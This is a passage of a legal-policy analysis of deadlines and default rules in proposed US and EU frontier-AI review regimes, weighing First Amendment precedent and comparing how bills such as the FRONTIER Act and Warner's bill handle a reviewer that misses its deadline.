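*FW/PBS* also loosened the rules. Justice O'Connor thought Dallas did not have to go to court to justify each refusal, partly because the city was not judging the content of anyone's speech. She also reasoned that a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong incentive to sue for one, whereas a cinema might drop a single film rather than sue. Only two other justices joined this part of her opinion, according to FindLaw's text of the decision.

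In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the full Court went further and held that the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to a content-neutral permit scheme, meaning one that does not depend on what the applicant wants to say. Such a scheme still needs clear standards and effective court review. The case was brought by people who wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana, and it challenged a rule that required a permit for park events of more than 50 people. That rule gave the park district 14 days to decide, which it could extend by another 14, so the case is poor support for a hold with no deadline.

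In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts D-4, L.L.C.* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how quickly courts must resolve licensing disputes. A Colorado city licensed adult businesses under fairly objective criteria, and the Court held that ordinary state court procedures were fast enough for disputes over those licences, so the city did not have to create a special fast track. But the Court also held that the right to file a lawsuit promptly is not sufficient, because a court can delay a licence as much as an official can.

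So a lawsuit like Barr's, the ordinary remedy when a federal agency is late, seems inadequate here. If a hold on a model restricts speech, Congress probably can't rely on such lawsuits to fix an indefinite delay.

Either line of cases could apply to a model review, depending on what the reviewer tests. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network examines what it does, while testing whether it will explain how to make a pathogen more contagious examines what its answers say, although the government's concern is still the disease. A power to refuse "harmful" or "misleading" models would be hard to call content-neutral, because an official could use it against a model whose political answers the administration disliked. Limiting the review to a closed list of measurable abilities would make the *Thomas* argument much stronger.

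### Whether releasing a model is speech

All of this matters only if the First Amendment covers the release, which may depend on whether the developer is releasing source code, weights, outputs or access through its servers.

The best precedents involve source code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him an export licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also objected that the export rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but set no time limit after a referral.

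The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), though it added that courts should consider what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted the program's function.

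Weights are harder to classify. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that they are instructions to a machine. Engineers can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of parameters. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, which he thinks the First Amendment generally does not protect.

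Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that the law can protect model weights even if people cannot read them, just as it protects the music on a compact disc whose pits nobody can read. Paradis regards a language model as an edited compilation of human writing because developers choose the training text. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would differ sharply from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. On this view, a law that restricts the release of weights must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

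Paradis answers the point about readability well, but the argument is weaker against a safety hold than against a law on political slant. If the reviewer blocks a model because it can take over a power company's network, the block has nothing to do with the developer's choice between Fox and MSNBC. *Corley* suggests that a court could treat the weights as partly expressive and still allow the restriction.

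The dispute over outputs is newer. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects them because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because a developer exercises editorial control when it picks training data and sets guardrails. Barthold now works for NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein answer that a chatbot's output usually does not express anyone's message. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of a beetle that no one at OpenAI has ever thought about.

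Judges have said little so far about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reported that the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis cursory.

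A widow suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The Eighth Circuit is reviewing a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images. Kosseff (2026) thinks the case may clarify how far governments can regulate AI (*Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*).

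These cases concern penalties for harm or for a prohibited use, not whether a company needs permission to release a general model. A court could find that a model's outputs are speech, make the company pay for damage those outputs cause, and still strike down a licence requirement.

Users' rights are probably the strongest basis for challenging a hold on hosted access. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, but thinks this rarely matters because most of them reach models through the cloud. A hold on every form of release would block cloud access too. Users could still use older models, which weakens their claim but may not defeat it.

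Those users might also sue when a developer won't, because a company that depends on its reviewer's goodwill may agree to one extension after another, as chemical makers do with EPA. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking who outside the labs would have standing to bring such cases. There is no clear answer yet.

If users' rights prove decisive, default-block will carry more free-speech risk for hosted models, which the government can still withdraw after a release by default, than for open weights, where a wrongful release is permanent. That would help a drafter who wants to treat the two differently. But publishing weights for anyone to download looks more like what Bernstein wanted to do than selling a subscription does, so a court might instead give open weights more protection than hosted models.

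### Which lapse rules would survive

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether model weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The precedents point to four protections: clear standards for approval and refusal, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. A rule for missed deadlines has to provide the prompt decision, but it can easily undermine the requirement to justify a refusal, because an official who stays silent gives no justification.

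The table shows whether a court would likely uphold each of four lapse rules. It covers only what happens after the deadline, although a court could also strike down the grounds on which the reviewer refuses models.

| Lapse rule | Release is speech and the review judges content | Release is speech but the review is content-neutral | Release is not speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may release after a short fixed period | Survives | Survives | Survives |
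| Hold ends unless the reviewer goes to court by the deadline | Probably survives, if the court must rule quickly | Survives | Survives |
| Hold continues, but the developer can get a quick court ruling | Probably fails | Probably survives | Survives |
| Hold continues with no time limit | Fails | Probably fails | Survives |

Even scholars who find the First Amendment objection to AI safety laws weak would have trouble defending an indefinite hold if the First Amendment applied. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would apply intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny and asks whether a rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They accept that a state would fail this test if it rejected every developer's safety certification unread. Leaving a submission unread indefinitely has the same effect.

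Making the reviewer go to court, as a draft bill from Anthropic also would, is the legally safest way to keep a hold in force past the deadline. But the main argument for blocking would be hard to use there. In the earlier break-even example, blocking could be worthwhile even though an overdue model had only a 2% chance of being seriously dangerous. A government lawyer who made that argument would be conceding that the model was probably safe while having to prove that it was dangerous.

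The statute could reduce this problem by letting the reviewer ask for a short extension on less evidence. For example, a judge might grant 14 more days if the reviewer identified an alarming result and the test needed to resolve it. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint while a court decides. An office that had not started its tests would have no result to show and would not get the extension, which would give it a reason to start on time.

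### Whether a national security finding changes the answer

The government has tried to stop publication on national security grounds before. In 1971 it asked the courts to keep the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court refused. Two justices in the majority would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

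In both cases the government had to go to court, and the courts ruled quickly. The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 17 days after the first article appeared. So a 30-day review followed by an urgent lawsuit is realistic if Congress tells judges to give these cases priority and lets them examine classified evidence in private.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is more helpful to the government. The Supreme Court upheld Congress's ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A court that followed *Holder* might accept a well-supported prediction that a model would help people make biological weapons. But in *Holder*, Congress had already banned the training by statute and officials had already named the groups, so the speech was not on hold while an agency decided whether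 to allow it.

Courts also don't accept every national-security claim. Earlier in 2026, a court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The digital-rights group EFF had called the designation retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that the June export controls on Anthropic's models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old encryption controls.

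A finding about a particular model could therefore justify a longer hold, but it would also be a decision, so a reviewer that made one in time would have met the deadline. A general finding by Congress that frontier models are dangerous would help show why the country needs a review, but not why a specific model should stay blocked when its reviewers have said nothing. For open weights, the reviewer would have to get its finding to a judge before the deadline, because an order is useless once someone else has published the material, as with the bomb article.

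## What current AI orders and bills do when time runs out

No American statute yet requires a developer to hold back a frontier model while officials review it. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit models voluntarily, and that summer officials kept some models from the public by other means. Several bills would write some kind of review or blocking power into law. Some of these measures have no deadline, and the most detailed bill puts its deadline on the government's order to stop a model, not on a review before release.

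### Thirty days of access under the June order

President Trump's order of 2 June gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and can give the government up to 30 days of access. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says this access comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government. The order therefore limits how long the government can have access before those partners do, and doesn't set a waiting period before a public launch.

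On day 31 the developer may give the model to its partners whether or not officials have finished testing. The order doesn't stop it from releasing the model to the public that same day, or even before the 30 days are up. The unpublished framework may cover more, such as how long the partners should have exclusive access, but because it is voluntary, it can't make early release an offence.

The order also contains a disclaimer, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section. Officials can't cite the section as authority for a licence, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them, and they used one of those powers ten days after the President signed the order.

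### Two holds with no known deadline

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and widened it once officials agreed.

Neither hold had a publicly known deadline, so neither could lapse. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, much less than the wait for a new chemical, but its customers could not have known on 13 June how long the hold would last. If officials had stopped working on the matter, the models would presumably have stayed offline. Applying for an export licence might not have produced a firm date either, since the rules that Bernstein challenged in the 1990s had an open-ended stage.

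The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a de facto licensing regime, although no single step created a licence. It also considers the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of the June order. That is debatable as a reading of the text, because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order. The practical argument is stronger, because a developer that has just watched the government take a competitor's models offline will probably treat a request to wait as an instruction. It would then give up its freedom to release on day 31, much as companies selling shares give up their 20-day right, and it has more to fear than they do if it refuses.

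Two episodes are a small sample, and OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6. But if the critics are right, developers face an unwritten rule that blocks release by default. This is worse for them than a written rule, because a developer that waits at an official's request has no deadline to enforce and no refusal to appeal. Barr could at least show a court that a deadline had been missed.

Some members of Congress want written rules. In August, a group of senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days the process and standards it uses to limit access to advanced models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) also urges the administration to work with Congress on a public and durable framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called current federal practice "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess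 push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

### The FRONTIER Act: a government order that lapses

Trahan's alternative is a bill she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains no hold before release. A developer must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it releases the model, but doesn't need anyone's approval to release it.

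The government's main power to stop a model is in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with making a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

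The Secretary can act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the developer must normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. A final order needs a full written finding. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The order takes effect and the developer withdraws the model |
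| 10 | 11 March | Last day for the developer to ask for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | 10 April | The Secretary's ruling is due, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | 15 April | The provisional order lapses |

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after ruling on that request. If the Secretary has not ruled by 15 April, the provisional order ends, and the Secretary can no longer replace it with a final one. The developer may put the model back on sale that day.

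The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless it rests on materially different facts. An official who misses the deadline therefore loses the case on the existing evidence, a harsher result than federal agencies usually face when they are late.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office mentions the 45 days and the hearing but not how they interact, which affects what each side should do. A developer should always ask for a hearing, because the Secretary then can't issue a final order until after ruling. Without a request, the Secretary can issue a final order at any time from the end of the ten-day application period until the provisional order lapses.

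A developer that expects the Commerce Department to be slow should also wait until day 10 to make its request. The ruling is then due on day 40, and the order lapses if the ruling is five days late. If the developer makes the request on day 1, the ruling is due on day 31, and the Secretary can be almost two weeks late before the order lapses. An early request makes more sense for a developer with a good answer, because a provisional order also ends seven days after the ruling if no final order has replaced it. A ruling on day 20 would end the order on day 27 unless the Secretary had issued a final order by then.

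Releasing the model by default is surprising here, because the Secretary has already looked at it and made a preliminary determination that a disaster is impending. The earlier break-even test assumed that 2% of overdue models were seriously dangerous. The chance that this model is dangerous should be far higher, and so should the benefit of continuing to block it.

The best defence of the bill is that the developer has almost no other protection during those 45 days. No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a constitutional claim. The Secretary can issue the provisional order without a judge's permission, sometimes without warning, and then rules on the developer's challenge to it. If the order could outlast its deadline, the Secretary could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never finishing the hearing.

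The deadline is also fairly easy to meet. The Secretary can appoint a hearing officer, and the hearing concerns one order, not every risk the model might pose. The text doesn't require the ruling to uphold the provisional order before a final one can follow, although a court would probably strike down a final order that contradicted the Secretary's own ruling. A rushed ruling on day 44 is a more likely problem than a missed deadline.

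Staffing could still be a problem. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, the bill's new office under the Commerce Department would write several sets of rules, license private evaluators, handle incident reports, collect fees and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. The Secretary must consult the head of the office but doesn't need their agreement, so a vacancy in that position shouldn't stop a ruling.

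### Exceptions and other deadlines in section 8

Section 8 does not pause its deadlines during a government shutdown. If the Secretary had served an order on 1 October 2025, the day a shutdown began, the ruling could have been due on 10 November. The shutdown ended on 12 November, which would have left three days for a ruling and a final order before the original order lapsed on 15 November. Work on an imminent threat to life would probably have continued during the shutdown because federal law makes an exception for it, but a drafter may not want to depend on that exception.

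The ban on repeat orders has two limits. New test results might count as materially different facts, so an official about to miss the deadline could commission another test, though the developer would argue that it only confirmed the old one. The ban also covers only similar activity, so after an order against public release lapsed, the Secretary could perhaps issue one against the developer's internal use of the model, even on the same evidence.

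A final order under this bill lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, so a hold can last for years, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date, made before the old order expires. If the Secretary does nothing, the order lapses and no longer binds the developer.

The section has a default-proceed rule for the order as a whole but, in effect, a default-block rule for a developer's request to lift it early. The Secretary must grant or deny such a request within 14 days, but the bill provides no consequence for missing that deadline. If the Secretary issues a final order on 14 April, and the developer repairs the model and applies on 1 May, an answer is due by 15 May. Without one, the order stays in force until 13 July, so the repaired model could be held for almost two more months. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix this, for example by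 ending the order after 30 days without an answer unless the Secretary had found that the repair failed.

The Secretary may also stay silent about a warning. The largest developers must hire a licensed private evaluator, which has 72 hours to tell the Secretary if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but has no deadline for deciding, and the model stays on sale in the meantime. This seems the most dangerous gap in the section, because the warning comes from a qualified outsider. Requiring a written answer within a few days would be a small burden, since such warnings should be rare.

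Finally, the bill rules out the approach the government took in June. It makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. After an order lapsed, the Commerce Department couldn't use export controls to address the same risk. It might still use them for another reason, such as keeping a model away from a hostile government, and the developer would have to persuade a court that the stated reason was a pretext.

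### Warner's bill: 21 days and a fine that depends on the reviewer

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, took a different approach in July. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer must give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA cannot block the release, and the developer may go ahead after 21 days even if the NSA has not responded.

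The bill's penalty could seem to block release until the NSA has finished its work, although the bill otherwise looks like a pure notice period. A developer that breaks the 21-day rule must pay at least $100,000 for each day its model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". That guidance is advice from the NSA, based on its testing before release, on how to reduce security threats. The NSA has no deadline for giving it.

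The fine applies only to a developer that breaks the 21-day rule, so a developer that gave access on time can release its model even if it never receives any guidance.

A developer that gives access late is in a more awkward position. Suppose it gives access on 22 February, a week before releasing the model on 1 March. If it keeps the model on sale, the fines continue until the NSA provides guidance, and the developer can't make the NSA hurry. The guidance might never come, because the bill describes advice informed by testing before deployment, and this model is already deployed.

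But before suing, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and showing that it has given the NSA access. If the Attorney General writes on 10 March, the developer has until 17 March. By then the NSA will have had the model for more than 21 days. On a literal reading, the developer could withdraw the model on 16 March, release it again the next day, and owe nothing.

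So Warner's bill doesn't block even the late developer for long. It penalises one that refuses to withdraw, and the penalty grows the longer the NSA gives no guidance. The minimum for ninety days without guidance would be $9 million, which is small for a company of this size and less than the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single day's violation of an emergency order. A court could set a higher figure, since Warner's bill has no upper limit.

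The correction procedure assumes that the developer can withdraw the model. A developer that published open weights too late couldn't show that it had withdrawn them. But it might argue that it no longer controlled the copies. Because the daily fine covers only models "controlled by" the violator, this developer could have a better defence than one that can still withdraw its model.

A second problem arises if the government sets up the system late. The bill requires every developer to enter its model in a federal registry before release, and gives NIST 90 days to build it. If the registry isn't ready on day 91, no developer can comply. The daily fine wouldn't apply, because it covers only the NSA rule, but releasing a model would still break the statute. The usual solution is a clause that starts the registration duty some weeks after the registry opens.

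### Licences and powers to block

A licence requirement is default-block, while a power to block leaves the developer free to release a model until officials exercise that power, whether or not the law contains a deadline. The two can look alike in a press release because both let officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a licensing requirement among the current bills. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A deadline alone wouldn't free a developer whose decision was late, as Barr discovered.

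The bill relies on private evaluators instead of government testers, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a delay. A review could miss its deadline because the evaluator was slow, the Commerce Department left a finished report unread, or the developer hired an evaluator with too few staff. A rule that allowed release whenever the deadline passed, whatever the cause, would give the developer a reason to choose the slowest evaluator. It would be better to start the government's review period when the evaluator's report arrives.

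The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, announced an outline in November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

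Whether an unfinished test blocks release would then depend on the draft's wording. If release requires a completed test, the draft is default-block, and the model stays on hold. If evaluators only have a right to test and the Secretary must decide to block, it is default-proceed, and the developer can release the model unless the Secretary acts. Either way, missed deadlines should be rarer, because evaluators who already work at the company can start before the model is finished. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Until then, a developer could release a model unless the Secretary had ordered it to stop.

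Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues consider the new version the least prescriptive of the three December bills, with no binding federal safety standards, and note that Obernolte has not formally joined it. Anyone relying on the 45-day timetable should check it against the revised text.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an older proposal from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer could not deploy such a model unless it took part in the programme and gave the Department the information it requested. Because this condition depends on the developer's conduct and not the Department's, a developer that has answered every request can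 argue that it may release the model while the tests are still running. But the Department could keep sending requests, and the developer would be out of compliance until it had answered the latest one. This would give the Department much the same power as being able to pause a review deadline by asking a question.

### Who has to go to court

Two other drafts would let the government block a model's release, but they differ on who has to sue. Senate leaders worked on the first in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the negotiators as John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Under this draft, the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact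 Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and how much power the government would hold was still in dispute. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

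Anthropic wrote the second draft and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency could suspend a model.

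Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's let the developer release the model if no one responds by the deadline. They differ on whether the model can be sold while a court reviews a government objection. Suppose officials object to a model on 1 March and the court takes four months to rule. Under the Senate draft, the model would stay off the market until July unless the judge suspended the block. Under Anthropic's, the developer could sell it during those months unless the judge ordered a temporary halt.

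Anthropic's approach is safer under the First Amendment, but it can be too slow, which matters most for open weights. A petition filed on the morning of a release won't stop the release unless a judge acts that day. A drafter who preferred this approach would need to add a short automatic hold, perhaps ten days from when the petition is filed, so that the court could rule before the model is released.

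### Europe: silence can start a test

The European Union already has a lapse rule for AI, but for a much smaller step than releasing a frontier model. Article 60 of its 2024 AI Act covers tests of certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, on real people before the systems go on sale. The company sends a testing plan to the national authority that supervises AI products. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the law treats the test and the plan as approved.

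However, if a country's law does not allow silent approval, the company still needs express authorisation. A company that sends the same plan to two countries on the same day could therefore test lawfully in only one of them on day 31, if neither authority has replied. This is awkward for companies, but it let the EU adopt a common deadline without overriding national rules on whether silence counts as approval, which differ widely.

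The article's other conditions make it tolerable to treat silence as approval. A test normally lasts no more than six months, though the company can extend it once. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the authority can inspect the test and stop it. Silence therefore permits a small, temporary and reversible test, as it does for an early drug trial in the United States.

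Public release of a frontier model has none of these features, and Article 60 doesn't cover it. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission, but not to wait for approval. The Commission can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw a model. A European developer that hears nothing may release its model because the Act imposes no hold.

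The table compares the position under each instrument when officials have done nothing.

| Instrument | Government's deadline | What the developer may do the day after |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days of voluntary access | Release the model, at the risk of action under another law |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | None known | Keep waiting |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None known | Legally, probably release more widely, but OpenAI waited |
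| FRONTIER Act (July), provisional order | 45 days, if the developer asked for a hearing and got no ruling | Put the model back on sale |
| FRONTIER Act (July), request to lift a final order | 14 days | Keep waiting until the order runs out |
| Warner's bill, access on time | 21 days of access | Release the model |
| Warner's bill, access late | None for the NSA's guidance | Withdraw the model and correct the violation, or stay on sale and risk daily fines |
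| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | None for completing the tests | Release the model, if it has met every request |
| MONITOR Act | Approval needed | Keep waiting, unless a clause provides otherwise |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before release | Depends on whether a completed test is a condition of release |
| Senate draft | None reported | Release the model unless the government has blocked it |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Release the model unless a court has blocked it |
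| EU AI Act, Article 60 | 30 days | Start the test, unless national law requires express approval |

### Where supporters and critics stand

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act mostly defend it as a clear national rule. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic representative Scott Peters called it a targeted bill that would replace a "fifty-state patchwork". That argument applied to the July text, which would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in several areas, but Hashim and colleagues observe that none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

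Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, thinks the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. His main complaint is the 18-month wait before most of it takes effect.

Anthropic's draft drew the angriest response. Hashim argued that it made a dangerous model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that evaluators wouldn't need a licence and would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc reported that Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, which doesn't address Hashim's objection.

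Senate negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier asked Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update. Neither position settles whether a model may be released if testing runs late.

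The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. Sponsors who want to try again will have to introduce new bills, and could then add the rules the current ones lack for what happens when a review misses its deadline.

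## Writing and testing a lapse rule for frontier AI

A sponsor writing a lapse rule into a new bill can draw on a debate that has continued since June 2026, when OpenAI announced a plan for federal oversight, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The plan would require the federal testing centre to evaluate the most capable models before release and within a fixed time. If the centre missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

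Khan (2026) gave the fullest reply in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Khan would prefer a missed deadline to trigger a time-limited extension instead of "an automatic green light".

### Arguments for letting the developer proceed

OpenAI's rule covers delays caused by an idle or overloaded reviewer. Making a developer wait seems unfair when it has handed over everything the law requires and can't hire more government testers itself. The chemicals programme shows how long such waits can become.

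Other critics of licensing worry more about hostile officials than slow ones. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that are out of political favour. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* criticises officials for giving no public reasons for the June export controls, and predicts that more such orders would make companies delay releases. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

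But default-proceed gives little protection against a hostile official, who can refuse the model on day 29. It wouldn't have helped Anthropic either, since the export controls had no known deadline to miss. It does force the official to sign a refusal that a court can examine, whereas under default-block the official can block the model by staying silent. Limiting the grounds for refusal would help more. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) suggests allowing an agency to act only on a list of specific violations, requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and making its decisions subject to quick court review.

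A hold also delays people who would use the model to defend their systems. If a new model finds security flaws that older ones miss, a power company waiting for it stays exposed for longer. However, defenders can have access before the public does. Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would set up a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could try frontier models before release. That would help a large utility with its own security team, but probably not a small hospital that relies on ordinary commercial products.

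Finally, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* warns that ad hoc intervention will make the United States lose its lead in AI to foreign rivals. This is a good argument against a block of unknown length, because no company can plan around one. It is much weaker against a 30-day hold, because a foreign company could release first only if it were less than 30 days behind, and the American developer could keep training its next model during the hold.

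Even some people who worry a lot about AI risk accept a time limit. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi finds it hard to object to a mandatory evaluation that has a deadline and doesn't itself block release. If the results were alarming enough, Zvi expects national security officials to step in whether or not the law gave them that power, and the big labs to cooperate. But that depends on the office getting test results before release, since without them nobody would know there was anything to react to.

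### Arguments for keeping the model on hold

Khan mainly objects that OpenAI's rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because an overloaded office is most likely to miss its deadline. In May the testing centre had about 30 staff and had received about $30 million since 2024, according to Federal News Network figures relayed by stephenvantran (2026). Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. Even with that much money, the centre would struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want and would have to build classified computing facilities.

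The same shortage also does damage under default-block, where it could cause a moratorium that Congress never voted for. Holding a model gives 30 people more time, but they may spend it on the next model in the queue. OpenAI proposes making evaluations mandatory only once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. That is sensible if the statute specifies who must certify that the centre is ready and by when. Otherwise, an administration that disliked the system could prevent it from ever starting.

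Khan also points out that liability after a catastrophe does not undo it. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on liability and disclosure because its evaluator could never block a release, even if it finished on time. If the evaluator didn't finish, the developer would have no findings to disclose. Khan's argument is strongest for open weights and weaker for a hosted model that officials can have switched off.

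Finally, a developer that may release on day 31 gains by wasting the first 30 days. Under Anthropic's framework, it would be a violation if an independent evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly, and the agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. Good clock rules already deal with most late answers and broken logins, as supporters of default-proceed can point out, but a developer could still use up review time by answering a simple question on time with 40,000 pages.

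### Mixed rules and their weaknesses

The best arguments for release and for continued hold concern particular circumstances, such as an idle review office or a release that can't be undone. A statute can treat those circumstances differently.

Khan's extension is the simplest mixed rule. The hold would end on day 30, but the reviewer could extend it once by publishing a written finding. The statute would have to forbid private agreements to extend the hold, to stop officials from relying on "voluntary" suspensions instead, as EPA does. The finding should name a specific test result so that officials can't reuse the same finding for other models.

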